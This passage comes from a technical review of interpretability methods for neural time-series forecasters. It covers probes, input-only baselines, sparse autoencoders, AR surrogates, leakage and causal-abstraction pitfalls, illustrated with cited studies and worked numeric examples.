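Yang and colleagues also tested whether the later layers could produce the right response. For each pair of histories, they used the network's derivatives to calculate a small edit to one layer's activations that should change the forecast by the expected amount, then ran the network with that edit. The edits worked in all 63 combinations, with a median response of 1.00 and a median error of 0.06.

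This success was close to guaranteed, because the forecast consists of 16 numbers and the edits could alter between 1,536 and 196,608, depending on the model. Some edit will therefore produce almost any change in the forecast, whether or not the network has any autoregressive structure.

A control with shuffled targets supports this reading. Yang and colleagues found that the effective edits for a given law lie mostly in a small number of shared directions, with a median of 16. They then repeated the calculation after giving each history the expected change from a different history, and the number of directions stayed the same in 51 of the 63 combinations. The small number probably reflects the length of the forecast, which can change in only 16 independent ways, more than anything about the parameters.

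The edits differ greatly from the activation changes caused by changing the input. The median cosine between the two was 0.028, and 99.6% of the input-induced change lay in directions that, to a first approximation, don't affect the forecast. In Chronos-2, where the edits can alter 13,824 numbers, even an arbitrary change would have about 99.9% of its squared size in such directions, so a high percentage is expected. The effect on the forecast is a better measure. By the same approximation, the input-induced changes produced a median of 28% of the expected response.

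The most useful result of these experiments for AR surrogates may be a comparison that Yang and colleagues made in 16 of the combinations. Pushing the activations in the direction that a probe had identified with the parameter produced only 3% of the expected response, while an edit that a separate linear model predicted from the original activations produced 59%. A probe can therefore read a parameter from a direction that is almost useless for controlling the forecast.

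### Baselines that see only the input

A probe's score should be compared with what can be recovered without the network. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, made this comparison for Toto, a forecaster built for computer monitoring data such as response times and disk use. Their probes predicted properties of real monitoring series: how often the system takes a measurement, the type of metric, the part of the system it comes from, and how many series belong together.

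They compared linear probes on Toto's activations with models trained directly on the input window, and with a probe on six summary statistics of the last part of that window. They also probed two altered versions of Toto, one with random parameters and one with its trained layers shuffled. The scores are macro-F1, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a method identifies each category and averages the ratings.

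| Label | Toto | Best model on the raw window | Six statistics | Random parameters | Layers reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement interval | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.409 | 0.547 | 0.567 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.347 | 0.398 | 0.420 |
| Part of the system | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.394 |
| Number of series | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.635 | 0.250 | 0.428 |

Toto's activations work better than the raw window for the first two labels and about equally well for the third. They work far worse for the number of series, partly because the neural models trained on the window had the count directly in their input. Without these comparisons, the score of 0.484 for the part of the system would look similar to the 0.545 for metric type. However, the raw-window models had only 500 training series in each run, so more data might close the remaining gaps.

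Least squares is the best way to estimate an AR weight from the input alone. With 256 values, a true weight of 0.8 and no measurement noise, its estimate is typically off by about 0.04. A probe can't do much better, because the network received the same values. A probe that does worse than least squares is therefore not evidence against the forecaster, and it is more informative to compare the forecaster with a version that has random parameters.

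Mavani and colleagues also tested whether a property that a probe can read from the activations affects the forecast. They blended activations from a series about to spike into those of a calm series, and compared the result with a blend from a randomly chosen series. The blend from the series about to spike gave the higher probe reading for 65.5% of the calm series on average, but the spikier forecast for fewer than half. This seems to be another case where the forecast doesn't respond to a property that a probe can recover. But the probe explained only about 11% of the variance in future spikes, no more than the six summary statistics did, so the blended-in series may have differed too little in that property for the difference to show in the forecast.

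### Soil moisture and snow in a river-flow network

In hydrology, the stand-in can be a physical quantity. River flow depends on how much water the soil and snow already hold, and hydrologists have long used simple models to track these stores. A network that predicts river flow from the weather could learn something similar without being given any data on the stores.

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, looked for representations of soil moisture and snow in an LSTM. This type of network reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the cell state, from each step to the next. They trained one network to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from a year of daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, plus fixed facts about each catchment. Soil moisture and snow were neither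 inputs nor outputs.

Earlier studies had compared single numbers in the cell state with snow or with the stores of a conventional hydrological model, in one case for only two catchments. A network can spread a quantity over many numbers, so Lees and colleagues fitted linear probes to the whole cell state. Each probe used the same weights in every catchment, which made it less likely to succeed by fitting local coincidences. The probes recovered soil moisture and snow depth with an R-squared above 0.8.

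Lees and colleagues ran two controls, shuffling the targets between catchments and shifting them in time. The results indicated that the information was specific to the right place and date, which rules out a probe that merely learned the usual seasons. The probe could still be reading recent weather from the cell state, because recent weather is also specific to a place and date. Soil moisture is roughly a running total of rain minus evaporation, so a linear probe on smoothed rainfall and evaporation would be a useful baseline. Snow is a stronger test because it accumulates only below freezing, and a weighted sum of past weather can't represent that threshold.

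Lees and colleagues took the probes' targets from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction that uses a model to calculate soil moisture and snow from weather data. They checked the soil results against satellite-based estimates. The probes therefore show that what the forecaster learned is consistent with an established model of where the water goes, and that model, like an AR surrogate, may be wrong in places.

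### Features without a concept chosen in advance

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers extract features from the activations first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a layer's activations through a much larger set of numbers, called features, only a few of which may be active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern.

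Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six places in a version of Chronos with 710 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, with 64 active at a time. To name the features, Mishra correlated their activity with known properties of synthetic series, such as trends, seasonality, level shifts and noise. Only 17.2% of the features received a name. Mishra still had to choose which properties to test after training, and didn't include linear dependence on past values, so a feature that tracked an AR weight would have gone unnamed or received the wrong name.

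Mishra then removed features one at a time, setting each to zero and rebuilding the activations from the others. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, which Mishra takes as evidence that the forecaster uses every feature tested. In the last encoder layer, however, the added error most likely comes from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations, and the individual features contribute almost nothing. The 200 separate removals there raised the forecast error by nearly identical amounts, averaging 2.37 with a standard deviation of 0.03. When Mishra removed the features cumulatively, the error was 3.59 at the start and 3.58 after all 200 were gone.

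Some features in the middle of the encoder clearly affect the error. Removing the most influential one raised it by 38.61, compared with a median of 1.26, and removing 64 together raised it from 2.61 to 25.32. Level shifts were the most common named pattern in that layer, so Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns. This inference is weak because the most common pattern in a layer doesn't show what its most influential features do. All the removals also used a single family of datasets.

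Yıldırım found far smaller effects in the one-layer PatchTST after replacing the activations inside its feed-forward block with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Language models often seem to pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. When a model does this, a larger autoencoder should uncover more of the features and preserve the output better. In PatchTST, an autoencoder with eight times as many features changed the forecast error by only 0.214% on average. Multiplying the activity of the most active features by five, one at a time, changed the forecasts by about 0.03 on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

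Yıldırım suggests that these benchmarks don't require a rich set of features, which would help explain why linear models do so well on them. The results fit that explanation but don't show that the network behaves like a linear model, because they cover only the feed-forward block. Attention and the residual connections may do much of the forecasting.

Yıldırım also cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features even from transformers with random parameters. The search for an AR feature therefore needs the same control as a probe, which is an untrained model. A researcher could run AR(1) series with many different AR weights through both a trained and an untrained Chronos, and look for features whose activity follows the AR weight only in the trained one. If removing such a feature weakened the forecast's response to the AR weight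 by more than the autoencoder's reconstruction error does alone, that would be good evidence that Chronos estimates the AR weight and uses it.

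## When a match shows what the network has learned

A simple model can match the data, a network's forecasts, or the computation that produces those forecasts. Researchers often call a match with the forecasts fidelity, and reserve faithfulness for an explanation that describes the computation. But Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, count an explanation as completely faithful if a surrogate built from it reproduces the network's output on every input, which is perfect fidelity.

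Each kind of agreement can occur without the other two. Vidal and Ferry point out that many models can be almost equally accurate on the same task while relying on different features, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. So even if an AR model forecasts electricity use well, the network may use a different rule.

Even an exact match doesn't show how the network computes its forecasts. Suppose an AR(2) model with weights 0.6 and 0.3 reproduces a network's forecasts exactly. The network might multiply each of the last two values by its weight and add the results. It could also add the two values first, multiply the sum by 0.3, and then add 0.3 times the latest value. For a window ending in 10 and 12, the first method gives 7.2 + 3 = 10.2 and the second gives 6.6 + 3.6 = 10.2. Only a network using the second method has a component that holds the sum of the two unweighted values, and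 the AR weights can't be used to predict what would happen if that component failed. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how the forecast responds to each past value.

Lastly, a network may compute the AR forecast in one component and use it, while other components add such large corrections that the final forecast looks nothing like it. To count as using the AR forecast, the network must do more than store it in that component. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model encodes from why it makes a prediction, and several foundation models have already shown this difference for the AR weight.

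### Rival simple models should match worse

A match with the AR model means little if another simple rule matches the network's forecasts just as well. The obvious alternatives are repeating the latest value and repeating the last season, such as yesterday's 24 hours. Both are AR models of a kind, with a weight of 1 on a single lag and 0 on the rest.

*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes a forecasting algorithm that takes the last few values of a series, searches the earlier part for the most similar stretch, and copies whatever followed it. Language models do something similar with attention heads known as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word after it. A transformer forecaster could plausibly learn the same method.

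When the algorithm matches the last two values of the series 3, 8, 10, 2, 5, 1, 8, 9, the closest earlier pair to (8, 9) is (8, 10), so it copies the 2 and 5 that followed. The table compares this rule with the others, assuming a season of four steps.

| Rule | Next value | Value after that |
|---|---|---|
| AR(2), weights 0.6 and 0.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Repeat the latest value | 9 | 9 |
| Repeat the last season | 5 | 1 |
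| Context parroting | 2 | 5 |

A further check is to change the 2 in the middle of the series to a 6. The copied forecast for the next step rises from 2 to 6, and the forecasts from the other three rules don't change.

Averaging sensitivities can obscure copying as well as thresholds. If a network copies the value from 24 hours before the target in half the windows and from 48 hours before in the other half, its average sensitivity to each value is 0.5, the same as in an AR model with weights of 0.5 on those two lags.

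Zhang and Gilpin tested copying as a forecasting method because Chronos often seemed to forecast chaotic systems that way. They gave the copying algorithm and six foundation models 512 past values from each of 135 simulated chaotic systems, and the copying algorithm had the lowest error. They also tested four other kinds of data, two of them measured in the real world. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps.

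| Data | Context parroting | Chronos | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.004 |

These errors measure how closely forecasts match the data, so they show that copying is a serious rival but not which forecasters copy. Chronos did better than copying when contexts were short, and Zhang and Gilpin infer that it also has other strategies, such as continuing a local trend. The comparison predates TimesFM 3, so the ranking may have changed.

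Copying works well on chaotic systems because they have no random shocks. In a noisy AR series, the copied value contains an old shock unrelated to the future. Even with a perfect match, the forecast is off by the difference between the old shock and the new one, so its expected squared error is twice that of the true AR model. A network trained on noisy consumption data can lower its error by averaging over many past stretches, and such an average is much harder to distinguish from an AR forecast.

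Another way to distinguish copying from autoregression is to vary the context length. Zhang and Gilpin argue that on a chaotic system, the one-step error of copying should shrink in proportion to *L* to the power −1/*d*, where *L* is the context length and *d* is the system's fractal dimension. If *d* is 2, four times as much context halves the error. A fitted AR model stops improving once its weights settle. A network whose error keeps falling at the predicted rate is probably looking up similar stretches of the context, perhaps several at once.

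### The match should survive new data

Two rules can make the same predictions on the data a researcher has but differ on other data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers trained to predict which bracket closes next in a sequence. The sequences contained 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the network's second attention layer and checked whether its predictions stayed the same.

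On familiar bracket patterns, a simplified network with keys and queries reduced to four dimensions agreed with the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

Another simplification, which put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position, erred in the other direction. It agreed well with the original on every test except deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version was slightly more accurate. So a surrogate that matches the original on one test with new data may not match it on another.

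The same happened with larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, although deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. Simplifying one attention head that seems to work as an induction head reduced agreement most. The simplification preserved copying least, with agreement of 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages when the next characters repeated an earlier word.

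Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features with the most variance and loses weaker ones that matter only on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small demonstration, using a network trained on one easy and one hard feature. With two principal components kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one until four were kept.

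These experiments simplify the network itself, whereas an AR surrogate is a separate model, but the same risk applies. An AR model can match a network through many ordinary weeks and then fail to match it in a cold snap. The AR weights have to stay frozen when the surrogate is tested on new data, since refitting them would produce a different surrogate. It's also best to choose new data on which the network still forecasts well, because disagreement where the network forecasts badly is weak evidence about its normal behavior.

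Explanations of time-series models are vulnerable to the same problem. Oublal and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild a model's input from a few concepts without changing the model's prediction. They trained it on one of the two hourly ETT datasets and tested it on the other, which comes from a different place. One of their scores, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well an explanation picks out the time steps that change the prediction. This score fell from 0.741 to 0.641 for their method and from 0.714 to 0.622 for a competing method, TimeX++.

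Their faithfulness score fell only slightly, from 2.12 to 2.09. It measures how much the prediction changes after they delete the relevant concepts and rebuild the input. A large change shows the deletion mattered, but the explanation can still be wrong about which time steps were involved. Errors in rebuilding the input also raise the score, because it compares the new prediction with the one for the original input. The fall in the score for time steps is the better guide to how well the explanations hold up on new data.

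### The component should contain only the concept

A component that matches the AR forecast may also contain other information. In concept bottleneck models this is called leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to it in 2021. For example, a bottleneck unit for "bone spur" might output 0.71 for one patient and 0.74 for another. Both values mean a bone spur is probable, but the network can use the difference between them to pass on unrelated information. A doctor who corrects the value then changes that information too.

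In 2022, Havasi and colleagues traced leakage to two causes. The list of concepts may be too short for the task, or the part that predicts the concepts may be too simple to capture how they depend on one another. To address these causes, they restricted each concept to yes or no, added a separate side channel for the missing information, and predicted the concepts one after another.

The free component in van Sprang and colleagues' bottleneck resembles that side channel. It can hold extra information, which should make leakage less likely, but neither the free component nor CKA prevents it. By the formula for one unrelated direction, a component with a CKA of 0.80 can hold an unrelated signal with 75% as much variance as the AR forecast. At a CKA of 0.99, the signal can still have 14% as much.

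The training objective hardly discourages small leaks. Suppose the AR component starts as a perfect match, and the network adds an unrelated signal to it with a tenth of the forecast's variance. CKA falls from 1 to 0.995. With two concepts and α at 0.3, this raises the loss by about 0.0007. The leak offsets this if it lowers the forecast's MSE by about 0.001, which is a half-percent improvement for a network with an MSE of 0.2.

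There is some reason to suspect leakage in practice, because the electricity network forecast just as well without its free component.

To test directly whether the network needs only the AR forecast from a component, the researcher fits a regression that predicts the component's activations from that forecast, replaces the real activations with the predicted ones, and runs the rest of the network. If the MSE stays at 0.20, the network needed only the AR forecast from that component. If it rises to 0.30, the network was probably using something else as well. Some of the rise could come from later layers failing on unfamiliar activations, so the researcher should then retrain those layers on the predicted activations. Any increase that remains reflects information lost in the replacement.

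Another useful control is a bottleneck trained on a meaningless concept, such as a randomly weighted sum of past values. If this network forecasts as accurately as the one with the AR concept, the second network's accuracy is not evidence that the AR forecast helped.

Leakage is easier to prevent here than with x-rays, because the AR forecast is available for every input. The designer can replace the component with the AR forecast itself, so that no other information can pass through. But the result is a hybrid of two models and no longer tests whether a network can learn the AR forecast.

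### The map between surrogate and network should be restricted

To compare an AR model with a network's internal activations, a researcher needs a map from those activations to the AR forecast. The map can simply select one component, or it can be a trained function. If the map is powerful enough, it can compute the AR forecast itself and produce a match even when the network has not learned to do so.

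*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network can pass an interchange intervention test as an implementation of almost any algorithm for the same task, if any reversible map is allowed. The map turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. The researcher swaps some of those numbers between two inputs, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network.

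The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer can still lead to every possible output. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and an algorithm whose steps fit the order of the layers. Under these conditions, the activations contain all the information about the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do after the swap and produce activations that lead the network to that answer.

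The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. With nonlinear maps, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models with random parameters. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained.

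That result seems to favour linear maps, but they have the same weakness as linear probes when the surrogate is an AR model. An AR forecast is a linear combination of past values, so it can be recovered with a linear probe from any layer that passes those values along.

Swaps don't fix the problem if the map can be any reversible linear function. Imagine a layer with two numbers. One, *u*, happens to equal the AR forecast, but no later layer reads it. The other, *v*, is the latest value, and the network outputs *v* as its forecast. Now describe the layer by *u* and the difference *v* − *u*, which contain the same information. The researcher swaps *u* and keeps the difference. Converting back gives

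new *v* = old *v* + (AR forecast of the source window − AR forecast of the base window)

If the base window ends in 10 and 10, the AR model forecasts 9.0 and the network forecasts 10. Swapping in *u* = 12.0 from another window raises the network's forecast to 13, exactly the increase of 3.0 that the AR model predicts. The network therefore passes the test even though it only repeats the latest value.

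Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found the same effect in real language models. A parasite feature combines two unrelated directions, one that only distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. In one case, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. In another, they looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Their map rotated the activations and then applied a general linear function to just two dimensions. Swapping values along one of these dimensions changed the tens digit as the carrying algorithm predicts.

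Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on those two dimensions to add. In the toy forecaster the same check is conclusive, because setting *u* to its average changes nothing.

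Limiting the map to rotations helps only partly. In the toy example, a 45-degree rotation would still move the forecast by half the AR difference when the latest value is the same in both windows. *Parasite Features* also includes a version of its theorem for rotations, under stricter assumptions.

One reply is that a contrived map shouldn't work on inputs it has never seen. Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments partly support this. The match was poor when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. But their maps also worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the test data must differ from the training data in a way that matters.

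Long before neural networks, philosophers met a version of this problem when asking what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. If any mapping between physical and computational states counts, almost any system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the question of which mappings to allow as the central issue, and argue that it is best approached through generalisation and prediction. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a conference presentation, proposes taking the constraints from the subject matter, in this case the rules of phonology and syntax. For electricity demand, the equivalent might be a model of how buildings lose heat.

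With an AR bottleneck, the safest choice is to use no trained map. Training assigns the AR forecast to a fixed component, so the researcher can swap that whole component. An ordinary forecaster requires some map, and the researcher again needs to run the search for it on an untrained copy of the network as a baseline.

### A powerful scoring method can hide a bad explanation

Kumar and Ahuja found a related weakness in how researchers evaluate explanations of image classifiers. These explanations list a few visual concepts, each weighted by how much it matters. To score an explanation, researchers have to turn its concepts back into predictions. Two earlier scoring methods did this by first reconstructing the input to the classifier's last layer, in one case with an extra trained network. The explanation's score then partly reflects what the scoring method added.

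Their test starts with the weights of the classifier's last layer, which are a perfect explanation by construction. They first randomised the importance of each concept, then the concepts as well. A sound score should get worse at each step. The table shows how often the reconstructed prediction agreed with the classifier's own.

| Scoring method | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
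|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

C-SHAP learns a million parameters of its own, and it gave the random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one. ICE ignores the importances, so its score couldn't show that they were wrong. SURF, which Kumar and Ahuja proposed, just takes a weighted sum of the concepts.

Even SURF's 97.5% looks too high for an explanation with random importances. It counts only the top prediction, so Kumar and Ahuja also measured how much probability the reconstruction assigns to the wrong classes. This error was 0 for the perfect explanation and 0.86 with random importances. They also scored seven published methods, using five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, still assigned 19.5% of the probability to the wrong classes, although its top prediction agreed 99.2% of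 the time.

SURF covers only the last layer, where a linear scoring rule fits the network's own computation. Deeper in the network, a low score could mean that the rule is too simple. But SURF's check with random explanations is easy to apply to forecasting. A researcher can shuffle the AR weights among the lags and see whether agreement with the network gets worse.

In a smooth series, swapping an autoregression's weights on the last two values may barely change its forecasts. For an AR(2) series with weights 0.6 and 0.3, the swapped weights give forecasts that correlate at 0.98 with the originals. A high correlation with the network's forecasts therefore can't confirm which lag has which weight. To interpret the weights, a researcher needs windows in which the last two values differ sharply.

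### Uses that don't require a true account

Many people who use surrogates don't need to know the network's mechanism. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present a formal theory of causal abstraction that includes graded faithfulness, which allows a simple model to describe a network approximately. How close the approximation must be depends on its use.

A surrogate used for debugging only has to point to a fault that someone can then confirm. Zhang and Gilpin use context parroting, which forecasts by copying from the context, for this purpose and don't propose it as a replacement for foundation models. On chaotic systems, the forecasts of TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos Bolt often flattened towards the mean while the true series kept oscillating. Context parroting preserved the oscillations, so the comparison exposed the fault even though these networks were evidently not copying.

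An operator can monitor the network by running an AR model alongside it and raising an alarm when their forecasts differ by much more than usual. If they normally differ by about 0.16 on standardised data, a difference of 0.8 is worth investigating, whichever forecast is wrong. This works as long as the usual difference is stable, even if the network contains nothing like an AR model.

The alarm depends on the two models failing differently. If a meter jams and reports the same value for days, the AR model and the network may both keep forecasting that value, so their forecasts will agree and the operator will get no alarm.
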